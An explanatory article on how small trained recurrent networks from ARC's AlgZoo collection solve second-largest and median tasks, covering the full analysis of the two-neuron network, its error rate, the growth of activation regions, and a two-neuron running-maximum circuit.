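# Running-maximum and order-statistic tasks as tests of what recurrent networks learn

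## The tasks, the networks and what has to be remembered

A recurrent neural network is a program that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates by the same simple arithmetic rule at every step. Training sets the numbers in that rule, called weights or parameters, by starting them at random values and adjusting them over many examples until the network's answers are mostly right. Because nobody chooses the weights individually, nobody knows in advance what method the network will learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify that method by studying a trained network's weights and the values inside it as it runs.

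Some of the smallest networks in this field take a short list of numbers and find the position of the second largest, or the median. Statisticians call a quantity defined by rank within a list an order statistic. The best-studied examples come from *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group working on AI alignment, released in January 2026. A correct program for each task takes only a few lines, but ARC was satisfied with its explanations of only the very smallest networks.

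### Finding the second largest number in one pass

Most of the work on AlgZoo concerns the second-argmax task, in which a network is given n numbers and must report the position of the second largest. ("Argmax" means the position of the maximum.) Positions start at zero, as in ARC's code. In the list (0.5, -1, 1.2, 0.9), the largest number is 1.2, at position 2, and the second largest is 0.9, at position 3, so the answer is 3. With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one, so the task requires a single comparison.

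A recurrent network receives each number only once, so it must store whatever it will need later as the number arrives. It cannot sort the whole list and look at the second entry, as someone with the full list in view could.

To give the position of the second-largest number in a list, a reader must remember the two largest values so far and their positions. Suppose that exactly one number, x, is still to come. If x is larger than everything so far, the answer is the position of the old largest number. If x lies between the two largest numbers so far, the answer is the position of x. If x is below both, the answer is the position of the old second largest. When two beginnings of a list differ in any of the four remembered quantities, the correct answers differ for some x, so a reader whose memory is identical after both beginnings must get one of them wrong. The same holds when several numbers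 are still to come, since all but one of them might be very low.

To find the second-largest number in a list, a network only has to remember the two largest numbers it has read so far. It can discard the rest, because a number cannot be the second largest once two larger ones have appeared. The memory needed therefore does not grow with the list, which makes the task possible for a network of fixed size. Finding the median takes more memory, because halfway through a list of ten, any of the five numbers read so far may still be the median.

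The textbook algorithm stores just those four quantities. Both slots start out empty, and an empty slot counts as lower than any number. For each new number there are three cases:

1. The number exceeds the stored largest. The old largest, with its position, moves into the second slot, and the new number takes the first.
2. The number lies between the stored second largest and the stored largest. It replaces the second largest.
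3. The number is below both. Nothing changes.

On the example list the memory develops like this:

| Number read | Largest so far | Second largest so far | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (position 0) | 0.5 at 0 | empty | 1 |
| -1 (position 1) | 0.5 at 0 | -1 at 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 (position 2) | 1.2 at 2 | 0.5 at 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 (position 3) | 1.2 at 2 | 0.9 at 3 | 2 |

In the third row, 1.2 arrives and 0.5 takes second place, although -1 arrived after 0.5. This works only because the algorithm kept both the value 0.5 and its position. The answer then depends on the last number. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.9, case 3 would apply and the answer would be position 0. If it were 2, the answer would be position 2.

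The argument about memory applies only to a network that always answers correctly. A network that is right 95% of the time may store something cruder than the four quantities, and even a perfect one could store them in a scrambled form rather than as four separate values.

### The networks

The network's memory is its hidden state, a vector of d numbers, one for each of its d neurons. Before the first number arrives all of them are zero. ARC gives the whole computation in three lines, where x_t is the number at position t:

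```
h_0     = 0
h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)     for t = 0, ..., n-1
logits  = W_oh h_n
```

The second line updates the hidden state. W_hi, a column of d weights, feeds the new number into the neurons, and W_hh, a d-by-d table of weights, mixes the old hidden state into the new one. The network adds the two contributions and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. After the last number, the third line multiplies the final hidden state by W_oh, a table with n rows, to produce n scores called logits, one for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest logit.

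A made-up network with a single neuron and both weights equal to 1 illustrates the update. At each step, it adds the new number to its memory and stores the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. On (0.5, -1, 1.2, 0.9), the hidden state is 0.5, 0, 1.2 and then 2.1. The second step erases the 0.5. A list that began with 0.3 and -1 would also have left zero, and no later step could tell the two lists apart. To do well on the second-argmax task, a network needs weights that make ReLU erase what no longer matters and keep the rest.

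The textbook algorithm tests conditions, overwrites slots and records positions. The network has no instructions for these operations and can only compute weighted sums and clip them at zero. It applies the same W_hi and W_hh at every step, and the step number is not among its inputs. A number's position can therefore affect the answer only through how repeated application of W_hh changes the trace that number leaves in the hidden state.

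The network also has no biases, the constant terms that most neural networks add inside each neuron. Multiplying every input by ten therefore multiplies every hidden value and every logit by ten, and the answer stays the same. This suits a ranking task, where scale does not matter. Adding 5 to every number also leaves the ranking unchanged, but the three equations do not guarantee that the network's answer will stay the same, so the network would have to learn that property in training.

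ARC writes M(d,n) for the network with d hidden neurons that it trained on lists of length n. The count of parameters follows from the shapes of the three tables: d weights in W_hi, d² in W_hh and nd in W_oh, so d + d² + nd altogether. candle-mi, an open-source library for interpretability work that includes its own version of the AlgZoo networks, uses the same count in the form d(1 + d + n). For the three networks that ARC discusses at length it comes to this:

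| Network | W_hi | W_hh | W_oh | Total | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M(2,2) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | about 99.99% | 50% |
| M(4,3) | 4 | 16 | 12 | 32 | 98.5% | 33% |
| M(16,10) | 16 | 256 | 160 | 432 | 95.3% | 10% |

More than half of the largest network's weights sit in W_hh, the table that carries the memory forward.

The accuracies are for inputs drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. About half of the numbers are therefore negative, and ties practically never occur. Each of the n positions is equally likely to hold the second largest number, so random guessing is correct with probability 1/n.

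Training minimised the cross-entropy loss rather than maximising accuracy directly. To compute this loss, the logits are converted into probabilities (raise e to the power of each logit, then divide by the sum), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right position. If the logits are 2, 0 and 0 and the first position is correct, that position gets a probability of about 0.79 and the loss is about 0.24. The loss is much larger when the network confidently picks a wrong position. ARC also used a small amount of weight decay, which discourages large weights. Neither the loss nor the weight decay specifies that the network must track a largest value, keep a second slot or distinguish cases, so any weights that put high probability on the right position can give a low loss.

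### Why ranking tasks make good tests

Several correct methods are known for this task, so an explanation of how a network solves it can be compared with them, which is not possible for most trained networks. A program can sort the list, or it can find the maximum, delete it and find the maximum again. It can also keep two slots, as above, or compute leave-one-out maxima, the largest value that remains after removing each position in turn. A claim that a network follows one of these methods has definite consequences for the hidden state at every step. A computer can generate as many test lists as needed and sort each one to get the right answer. The complete set of weights of M(16,10) fits on a page.

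Before AlgZoo, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained recurrent networks on 62 small algorithmic tasks and built an automatic method for turning each network back into a Python program. They favoured tasks whose known solutions involve minimum, maximum, majority or absolute value, because they expected ReLU networks to learn these more easily than other nonlinear operations. Their method recovered a fully correct program for 32 of the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved.

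Two features of that experiment made extraction easier than it is for AlgZoo. First, the inputs were bits and integers, so the hidden states fell into separate clusters, and the method could treat each cluster as a symbol and write out a lookup table. Real-valued inputs, such as AlgZoo's Gaussian draws, give hidden states that vary continuously, so they can't be listed in a finite table. Second, Michaud and colleagues excluded every task on which training fell short of 100% accuracy. AlgZoo's networks make mistakes, nearly one in twenty for M(16,10), and a full account of such a network has to cover those too, which a textbook algorithm can't do because it makes none.

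The network may also have learned a solution that textbooks don't describe. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks with identical training settings that solved the same task in qualitatively different ways, although the differences fell into a handful of classes. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) examined thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks and also found that networks that perform equally well can have very different internal solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks that generate rhythms, and recommends repeating an analysis over several training runs to separate the robust parts of a mechanism from those specific to one run.

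All of this comes from computational neuroscience and carries over to ranking networks only by analogy, but the advice about repeated runs applies directly. M(16,10) is a single network that Zihao Chen trained and analysed before ARC standardised its code. AlgZoo also contains five networks of the same architecture, each trained from a different random start. ARC expects them to be fairly similar to M(16,10) but had not analysed the default one at the time of the release. Findings about particular neurons in M(16,10) have so far been shown only for that network, though anyone can check whether they hold in the other five.

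### The AlgZoo collection

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), the January 26 post that introduced the collection, describes networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters in four families, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the second-argmax family. The candle-mi documentation names the other three and defines their correct answers in code. The argmedian networks give the position of the median, and the median networks give its value. Both are recurrent networks of the kind described above, except that a median network has a single output instead of n logits. A median network with two neurons therefore has 2(1 + 2 + 1) = 8 parameters, the minimum in ARC's range.

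The fourth task is to find the length of the longest cycle in a list of whole numbers, which does not depend on rank. Each number gives the position to visit next, and a cycle is a path that returns to its starting position. In (1, 2, 0, 3), the path from position 0 goes to 1, then 2, then back to 0, while position 3 points to itself, so the longest cycle has length 3. The networks for this task are small transformers, the architecture used in today's language models. They process all positions at once, so they do not have to remember earlier inputs.

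The ranking families partly overlap. The median of three numbers is the second largest, so M(4,3) and an argmedian network for lists of three have the same correct answer on every input. For longer lists the tasks differ. candle-mi reports 6,960 weight files in the whole collection, with hidden sizes from 2 to 32 and lists of 2 to 10 items, so an explanation of one network can be tested on many others.

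Two parameter counts drew attention to the release. The largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it has spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC says it has failed to understand that one. By ARC's demanding standard, a full explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights alone, so a plausible story about what the neurons do is not enough. Hilton argues that the field has put too little work into understanding slightly complex networks completely, compared with the work it has put into partly understanding enormously complex ones. The two counts support his argument, but they also depend on which networks ARC chose to study. Many AlgZoo networks have between 32 and 432 parameters, and ARC does not claim to have tried and failed to understand those.

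## Two networks small enough to explain completely

M(2,2) reads two numbers, x_0 and then x_1, and outputs the position of the smaller one. It is wrong for roughly one pair in 13,000. ARC analyzed the weights to explain why the network is almost always right and to derive its error rate. ARC also used this analysis to construct by hand a network of the same shape that makes no errors. The handcrafted network is easier to follow, and the trained one is an asymmetric version of it.

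### A comparison in two neurons

These are the handcrafted weights:

```
W_hi = ( +1 )     W_hh = ( -1  +1 )     W_oh = ( +1  -1 )
       ( -1 )            ( +1  -1 )            ( -1  +1 )
```

When the network reads x_0, the first neuron stores ReLU(x_0) and the second stores ReLU(-x_0). If x_0 is 0.5, the hidden state is (0.5, 0), and if x_0 is -1, it is (0, 1). A single neuron would map either all negative numbers or all positive ones to 0, but the pair preserves x_0, which always equals the first value minus the second.

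When x_1 arrives, the first row of W_hh takes the second neuron's value minus the first, which is -x_0 whatever the sign of x_0. Adding x_1 gives x_1 - x_0. The second row has the opposite signs and gives x_0 - x_1. After ReLU, the final hidden state is

```
h_2 = ( ReLU(x_1 - x_0), ReLU(x_0 - x_1) )
```

One of the two values is the gap between the numbers and the other is zero. If x_1 is larger, the gap sits in the first neuron, and if x_0 is larger, it sits in the second. W_oh then turns this into the logits x_1 - x_0 for position 0 and x_0 - x_1 for position 1. Position 0 therefore gets the higher score exactly when x_0 is the smaller number. Four pairs, one for each combination of signs, show the arithmetic:

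| Input | State after x_0 | State after x_1 | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.2) | (0.9, 0) | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, -0.3) | position 0 |
| (0.5, -1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (-1.5, 1.5) | position 1 |
| (-1, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, -1.5) | position 0 |
| (-0.9, -1.2) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0.3) | (-0.3, 0.3) | position 1 |

The derivation doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, so the network is right for every pair except exact ties, which have no right answer.

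### Rescaling the trained weights

The trained weights are less tidy than these, but part of the difference is only in the scale of the values the neurons store. Suppose a neuron has an input weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 3 to a logit. When the network reads 0.5, the neuron stores 2 and adds 6 to the logit. With an input weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 12, the neuron would store 0.5 and still add 6.

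The same exchange works for any neuron and any positive number c. It divides all the neuron's incoming weights by c and multiplies all its outgoing weights by c. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), this divides the neuron's value by c, and the outgoing weights compensate exactly. (The weight from a neuron to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so it doesn't change.) ARC sets c to the absolute value of each neuron's input weight, which turns every input weight into +1 or -1. The sign has to stay because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. candle-mi includes the same transformation, and its documentation describes the rescaled network as producing identical outputs for all inputs.

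After rescaling, M(2,2) has this form:

```
W_hi = ( +1 )     W_hh = ( -p  +q )     W_oh = ( +  - )
       ( -1 )            ( +r  -s )            ( -  + )
```

Here p and s are positive and at most 1, while q and r are at least 1. The signs match those of the handcrafted network, in which p, q, r and s all equal 1.

With only two positions to choose from, the answer depends only on Δ, the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. The network is right if Δ is positive when x_0 is larger and negative when x_1 is larger. Given the signs in W_oh, Δ equals B times the second neuron's final value minus A times the first neuron's, where A and B are positive.

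### The six regions

The first step is the same as in the handcrafted network. The second step differs a little, because p, q, r and s are not exactly 1. When x_0 is positive, the neurons end up at ReLU(x_1 - p·x_0) and ReLU(r·x_0 - x_1). When x_0 is negative, they end up at ReLU(x_1 - q·x_0) and ReLU(s·x_0 - x_1). Each neuron therefore compares x_1 with a different, slightly wrong multiple of x_0.

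Each pair can be plotted as a point on a plane, with x_0 on the horizontal axis and x_1 on the vertical axis. A neuron switches on or off where the expression inside its ReLU is zero, for instance where x_1 = p·x_0. The network has no biases, so these points lie on a line through the origin. Only half of that line is a boundary, because a different expression applies once x_0 changes sign. Four such rays, together with the two halves of the vertical axis, where x_0 changes sign, divide the plane into six wedges.

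Within a wedge, the same neurons are on throughout. Each ReLU then either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so Δ is a plain weighted sum of the two numbers. ARC writes it as Δ = a_0·x_0 - a_1·x_1 and shows that both coefficients are positive in every region. A function of this kind, with a separate linear formula in each region, is called piecewise linear. Working the formulas out from the weights gives:

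| Sign of x_0 | Where x_1 lies | Neurons on at the end | a_0 | a_1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above r·x_0 | first | A·p | A | a_0 smaller |
| positive | between p·x_0 and r·x_0 | both | A·p + B·r | A + B | nearly equal |
| positive | below p·x_0 | second | B·r | B | a_0 larger |
| negative | above s·x_0 | first | A·q | A | a_0 larger |
| negative | between q·x_0 and s·x_0 | both | A·q + B·s | A + B | nearly equal |
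| negative | below q·x_0 | second | B·s | B | a_0 smaller |

In four of the six regions, only one neuron is on at the end, and the network is always correct. In the first row, both numbers are positive and x_1 is larger, so Δ should be negative. It is, because the formula subtracts A·x_1 from the smaller quantity A·p·x_0. The coefficients differ, but the difference pushes Δ further towards the correct sign. If p were 0.2 instead of close to 1, Δ would be even more negative. The other three rows with a single active neuron work the same way.

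The two regions where both neurons are on contain the diagonal line x_0 = x_1, and all close comparisons between numbers of the same sign fall there. For Δ to change sign exactly on the diagonal, the two coefficients would have to be equal. When x_0 is positive, that requires B(r - 1) = A(1 - p), so r must exceed 1 by enough to offset p's shortfall below 1. If A and B were equal, for example, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2 would satisfy this. When x_0 is negative, q and s must balance in a similar way.

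Training therefore had to get the signs and rough sizes of the weights right and also produce two numerical coincidences. It came close on both. ARC reports that a_0 and a_1 agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 in the two regions on the diagonal. In the handcrafted network these regions have no width, because the rays bounding them lie on the diagonal.

### From the mismatch to the error rate

Suppose a_0 is larger than a_1 by 1 part in 2,048. Δ then changes sign on the line x_1 = (1 + 1/2048)·x_0, which is slightly steeper than the diagonal, and the network is wrong for every pair between the two lines. For the pair (1, 1.0002), the correct answer is position 0 because x_0 is the smaller number. But 1.0002 is less than 1 + 1/2048, which is about 1.0005, so Δ is positive and the network picks position 1. It gets (1, 1.001) right because 1.001 is above 1.0005.

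The two inputs are independent Gaussian draws with the same variance, so a random pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The probability that it lands in the wedge between the lines is therefore the wedge's angle in radians divided by 2π.

A line with slope 1 + δ makes an angle of about δ/2 radians with the diagonal when δ is small. There are two thin wedges of wrong answers, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative, so together they take up an angle of about δ. With δ = 1/2048, the error rate is

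```
(1/2048) / (2π) = 1/12,868
```

The resulting estimate is about 1 in 13,000, which ARC finds very close to the error rate measured by running the network. The rounding in "1 part in 2^11" makes this estimate approximate. ARC notes that computing the coefficients precisely would have made it exact up to floating-point rounding.

The analysis also identifies each error. M(2,2) never fails when the two numbers have opposite signs, and it fails on numbers of the same sign only when they differ by less than about one part in 2,000. Testing on random pairs would take a long time to reveal this. candle-mi's documentation reports 100% accuracy for M(2,2) on 10,000 samples. At an error rate of 1 in 12,868, a run of that length has no errors about 46% of the time, so the test could not have distinguished M(2,2) from the perfect handcrafted network.

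Training could leave the small mismatch in place because moving the line the last fraction of a degree would correct some answers but hardly reduce the loss. Close to the diagonal, the two logits are almost the same, so each position gets a probability of about one half and the loss is about 0.69 whichever side of the line the pair is on.

By ARC's own measure, an information count of around 40 bits, this is a full understanding of M(2,2). The claim seems fair, because the argument starts from the weights, covers every possible input and predicts the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

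### Three numbers and four neurons

M(4,3) has to find the middle number in a list of three, and it is right on 98.5% of lists. Depending on x_2, the last number, the middle number is the larger of x_0 and x_1, the smaller of them, or x_2 itself. The network therefore has to keep both x_0 and x_1 through the second step, whereas M(2,2) keeps only the result of comparing them.

According to ARC, the analysis of M(4,3) is broadly similar to that of M(2,2), but it uses approximate symmetries in the network to replace several calculations with one, rather than going through the regions one at a time.

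The task has a symmetry that illustrates the idea. Changing the sign of all three numbers turns the largest into the smallest but leaves the middle one in the middle, so the correct answer is the same for (0.5, -1, 1.2) and (-0.5, 1, -1.2). A network would share this symmetry if its neurons came in pairs with input weights +1 and -1, and its other weights stayed the same when the members of every pair traded places. Flipping the signs of the inputs would then only make the paired neurons swap values, and the logits would not change. Every region would have a mirror image with the same share of errors, so checking half of the regions would be enough.

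In a trained network, such a symmetry is only approximate. The coefficients of two mirrored regions differ slightly, so treating the regions as exact mirror images saves computation but adds a small error. ARC made two estimates of M(4,3)'s accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. Two sets of notes, *Symmetric RNNs* by George Robinson and *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models* by Jacob Hilton, cover these symmetries, which the post that introduced AlgZoo does not list. ARC describes the estimates as roughly as efficient as random sampling, but it is less sure that it fully understands M(4,3) than it is for M(2,2).

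The analysis again led to a better handcrafted network, this time after correspondence with Michael Sklar. It is 99.99% accurate, failing on about one list in 10,000, while M(4,3) fails on about one in 67. ARC mentions extra neurons only for its handcrafted network for lists of ten, so the one for lists of three presumably has four neurons, like M(4,3). If so, four neurons are enough for nearly perfect answers, and most of M(4,3)'s errors come from the weights that training reached rather than a lack of memory.

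A handcrafted network that performs well shows that a method works in this architecture, but the trained network might use a different method. There is no such doubt for M(2,2), because the handcrafted weights have the same signs as the trained ones and sit at the edge of the ranges that ARC found. For M(4,3), the handcrafted network's accuracy does not show how closely it corresponds to the trained one.

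### Why checking every region stops working

Each region is easy to analyse once we know its activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on at each step. A short routine in candle-mi then computes how much the number at position t contributes to the logits. It starts with W_hi and sets the entries of neurons that are off at step t to zero. For each later step, it multiplies the result by W_hh and sets the entries of neurons that are off at that step to zero. Finally, it multiplies by W_oh.

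The third row of the table for M(2,2) can serve as a check. When x_0 is positive, only the first neuron is on after the first step, so each unit of x_0 contributes (1, 0) to the hidden state. Multiplying by W_hh gives (-p, r). Only the second neuron is on after the second step, which leaves (0, r), so each unit of x_0 adds B·r to Δ, as in the table.

The difficulty is the number of regions. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers applies dn ReLUs, each of which can be on or off, so there are at most 2^(dn) activation patterns. Most of these never occur. M(2,2) has 16 conceivable patterns, but exactly one neuron is on after the first step, and at least one is on after the second. That leaves two options for the first step and three for the second, so there are six regions.

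Geometry also lowers the limit on the number of patterns for the larger networks. In M(4,3), the first number can only be positive or negative, which gives two patterns. When the second number arrives, each of the four neurons contributes at most one ray on each side of the vertical axis, and four rays cut each side into at most five pieces. At the third number, the boundaries are planes in three-dimensional space, and four planes through one point cut space into at most 14 pieces. The limit is therefore 2 × 5 × 14 = 140 patterns. The same reasoning for 16 neurons and ten numbers gives a limit of about 6 × 10^32.

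| Network | Places where a ReLU can switch | Ceiling 2^(dn) | Ceiling from geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(2,2) | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| M(4,3) | 12 | 4,096 | 140 |
| M(16,10) | 160 | about 1.5 × 10^48 | about 6 × 10^32 |

These are upper limits, and the true counts may be much smaller. Even so, the figure for M(4,3) shows why ARC did not want to rely on checking every region of that network. In a list of three, two differences between logits determine the answer, and each has three coefficients. With 140 regions, explaining this network of 32 weights would mean inspecting 840 numbers. Explaining M(2,2), which has 10 weights, meant inspecting 12.

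ARC argues that in deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially, so a region-by-region explanation becomes far longer than the network itself. The 432 weights of M(16,10), stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 13,824 bits. With more than about 14,000 regions, an explanation that made a single yes-or-no check in each one would be a correct list of facts about the network, but it would be longer than the list of weights.

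The share of inputs in each region also gets harder to calculate as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, it is an angle divided by 2π. In three, it is the share of a sphere's surface inside a patch with straight sides, and there are still formulas for it. In ten, there is no comparably simple formula, so even a complete list of regions would not immediately give the network's accuracy.

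Researchers who study regions for other reasons face the same obstacle. In *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024) use the number of regions to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. They note that the exact number often can't be computed in practice, so researchers work with bounds. *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (2024) reports that, until recently, researchers had computed the regions only on two- or three-dimensional slices of the input space or estimated them by random sampling. It presents a parallel algorithm for listing them exactly, and Drammis, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present others in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*.

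Such work is also relevant to recurrent networks, since a recurrent network that reads ten numbers is equivalent to a ten-layer network that uses the same weights in every layer and receives one new number at each. Faster enumeration lets people analyze larger networks the way they analyze M(2,2), but the number of regions still grows exponentially, and no algorithm can list them in fewer steps than there are regions.

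For networks too large to enumerate, candle-mi runs many inputs, records the activation pattern of each and ranks the patterns by how often they occur. This can show that a few regions hold most of the inputs. But the list omits any region that none of the inputs entered, and the counts come from running the network, not from its weights. ARC believes that checking every region is no longer viable for M(16,10), and looked in that network for small groups of neurons that compute a recognisable quantity.

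## How two neurons keep a running maximum

Neurons 2 and 4 are the first such group that ARC describes in M(16,10). Together they track the running maximum, the largest number read so far, which is one of the four quantities in the textbook algorithm. If their weights are exactly the round numbers ARC gives, a few lines of algebra prove what the pair computes.

### Building a maximum from a ReLU

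The circuit relies on an identity that holds for any two numbers a and b:

```
max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a - b)
```

The maximum of a and b equals b + ReLU(a - b). If a is larger, the ReLU outputs the difference a - b, and adding that to b gives a. If b is larger, the ReLU outputs zero and the sum is b. For example, a = 1.2 and b = 0.5 give 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, and a = 0.9 and b = 1.2 give 1.2 + 0 = 1.2.

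A network can keep a running maximum by applying this identity at every step, with b as the maximum so far and a as the new number. If the new number is larger than the stored maximum, the stored maximum rises by the difference; otherwise it stays the same.

A recurrent network without ReLU could not keep a running maximum. Each of its hidden values would be a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that don't depend on the inputs. A weighted sum that gives 1 for the list (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1) must give 2 for (1, 1), but the maximum of (1, 1) is 1.

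One ReLU neuron isn't enough either. When it reads a number x, it replaces its value h with ReLU(w·h + u·x). The weight u must be positive, because otherwise the neuron would be at zero after any positive first number. We can then rescale the neuron's value so that u = 1. After a first number of 1, the neuron stores 1. If the second number is 0, it should still store 1, which requires w = 1. But then a second number of 1 raises the stored value to 2. The made-up one-neuron network in the first section has these weights, and it ended on 2.1 for a list whose maximum is 1.2.

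A single ReLU neuron cannot compute this identity directly, because it applies the ReLU to its whole input sum, while the identity adds b outside the ReLU. A second neuron can carry b separately, and the network can add the two values at the next step.

### The circuit in M(16,10)

After rescaling, the weights of neurons 2 and 4 are approximately these:

| | From the new number | From neuron 2 | From neuron 4 | From the other 14 neurons |
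|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into neuron 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Into neuron 4 | +1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |

Writing n2 and n4 for the values of the two neurons and x for the new number, the update is

```
new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)
new n4 = ReLU(x - n2 - n4)
```

Rescaling accounts for only some of these round numbers. It can set neuron 4's input weight and one of the two weights between the neurons to 1, but it can't change the weight from a neuron to itself or the product of the two weights between the neurons. Training therefore produced the +1 from neuron 2 to itself, the -1 from neuron 4 to itself and the product of -1. It also brought neuron 2's input weight and the 28 weights from the rest of the network close to zero.

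The proof uses the sum S = n2 + n4. The claim is that after any number of steps, S is the largest of 0 and all the numbers read so far. Before the first number, both neurons are at zero, so S = 0 and the claim holds. Suppose it holds at some later point and x arrives. S can't be negative, so ReLU(S) is just S, and the update becomes

```
new n2 = S
new n4 = ReLU(x - S)
new S  = S + ReLU(x - S) = max(S, x)
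```

The last equality follows from the identity with a = x and b = S. The new sum is therefore the larger of x and the old maximum, so the claim still holds after the network reads x. By induction, it holds for a list of any length.

The same three lines show what each neuron holds. Neuron 2 takes over the old sum, so it always holds the maximum one step late. Neuron 4 holds the latest increase, the amount by which the newest number raised the maximum, and it is zero if the newest number did not raise it. On the list (0.5, -1, 1.2, 0.9), the two neurons take these values:

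| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| -1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The ReLUs provide all of the circuit's memory. Without them, the new sum would be S + (x - S) = x, so the pair would lose the maximum at every step. On the example list, the sums would equal the inputs: 0.5, -1, 1.2 and 0.9.

Neuron 4 is positive only when the newest number sets a new maximum above zero, so it also signals case 1 of the textbook algorithm. With exact weights and Gaussian inputs, it would be positive at about 2.2 of the ten steps on average. (The k-th number is the largest so far with probability 1/k, and the largest of k numbers is positive with probability 1 - 1/2^k. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for k = 1 to 10 gives 2.24.)

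When a new maximum arrives, neuron 2 still holds the old one, which is now the second largest number (0.5 in the third row of the table). One step later, neurons 2 and 4 no longer hold it. The lists (0.5, -1, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.2, 0.9, 0.5, -1) both end with 1.2 in neuron 2 and 0 in neuron 4, but the correct answers are positions 3 and 1, respectively. The other 14 neurons must supply the missing information, and some of them, including neurons 1, 6 and 7, take input from neuron 2, neuron 4 or both.

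After M(16,10) was released, Martin Keane posted informal notes that sorted its neurons into three groups by behaviour and recurrent weights, and set neurons 2, 4 and 9 apart as special cases. This is consistent with ARC's finding that neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate unit, but the proof from the weights is much stronger evidence for what the two neurons compute.

### The floor at zero

The sum starts at zero and can't fall, so the circuit computes the largest of 0 and the inputs. If every input is negative, both neurons stay at zero. The textbook algorithm avoids this by using empty slots, which neurons 2 and 4 can't represent because ReLU never outputs a negative value.

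The floor has the same effect as an extra 0 at the start of the list. If at least two of the original numbers are positive, the extra 0 is not among the two largest, so it can't change the answer. If fewer than two are positive, it may remove information needed to find the answer. For instance, (-1, -0.5, 1.2) and (-0.5, -1, 1.2) both leave neuron 2 at 0 and neuron 4 at 1.2, although the second largest number is at position 1 in the first list and at position 0 in the second.

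Ten Gaussian inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely sign patterns. One pattern has no positive number and ten have exactly one, so the second largest number is negative in 11 of 1,024 cases, or about 1.1%. The floor can affect only these cases, and it may cause fewer errors than that, because other neurons may carry information about negative numbers, as the second neuron of M(2,2) does, and even a guess is sometimes right.

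M(16,10) is wrong on 4.7% of lists, or about 48 in 1,024. Even if it failed on all 11 affected cases, the floor would account for less than a quarter of its errors.

### Weights that are only close to 1

The proof assumes weights of exactly 0, 1 and -1, but the trained weights only approximate these. ARC acknowledges that it has not dealt with the resulting error, and says this error matters more for more complex neurons.

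While no new maximum arrives, neuron 4 is at zero, and at each step neuron 2 multiplies its own value by its weight to itself. If that weight is not exactly 1, the stored maximum drifts. Suppose the weight were 1.02, a hypothetical value not measured from M(16,10). The stored value would grow by about 20% over nine steps, so a maximum of 1.2 at the start of the list would become about 1.4 by the time the tenth number arrived. If the tenth number were 1.3, neuron 4 would stay at zero and the circuit would miss the new maximum. With a weight of 0.98, the stored value would shrink by about 17% over nine steps, and a number slightly below the true maximum could register as a new one.

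A new maximum removes most of the drift. If the stored value has drifted to S and a larger number x arrives, neuron 4 stores x - S and neuron 2 stores about 1.02·S. Their sum is about x + 0.02·S, which leaves only one step's worth of error. The drift in the final value therefore depends mainly on how many numbers follow the maximum. In a random list of ten, the maximum is equally likely to be at any position, so on average 4.5 numbers follow it. Longer lists would leave more time for drift.

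Drift in the stored maximum can cause a wrong answer because the network compares the drifted value with a new number that has not drifted. If all the hidden values grew by the same factor, the answer would stay the same, just as it does when all the inputs are rescaled.

### How many layers a maximum needs without recurrence

A feedforward network receives all its inputs at once and passes them through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. Every hidden layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies ReLU. For two numbers, one hidden layer is enough, and Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, gives a version with three neurons:

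```
max(x_1, x_2) = ReLU(x_1) - ReLU(-x_1) + ReLU(x_2 - x_1)
```

The first two neurons preserve x_1 through the ReLU whether it is positive or negative. In M(16,10), neuron 2 alone carries the old maximum, which works because the stored value is never negative. This saves a neuron, but the circuit cannot store a maximum below zero.

For more than two numbers, the layers can work like a knockout tournament, in which each layer compares pairs and passes on the larger number from each. Ten numbers become five, then three, two and one, which takes four hidden layers. Each comparison uses three neurons and each unpaired number uses two, for a total of 31 neurons. For n numbers, this method needs log2(n) hidden layers, rounded up.

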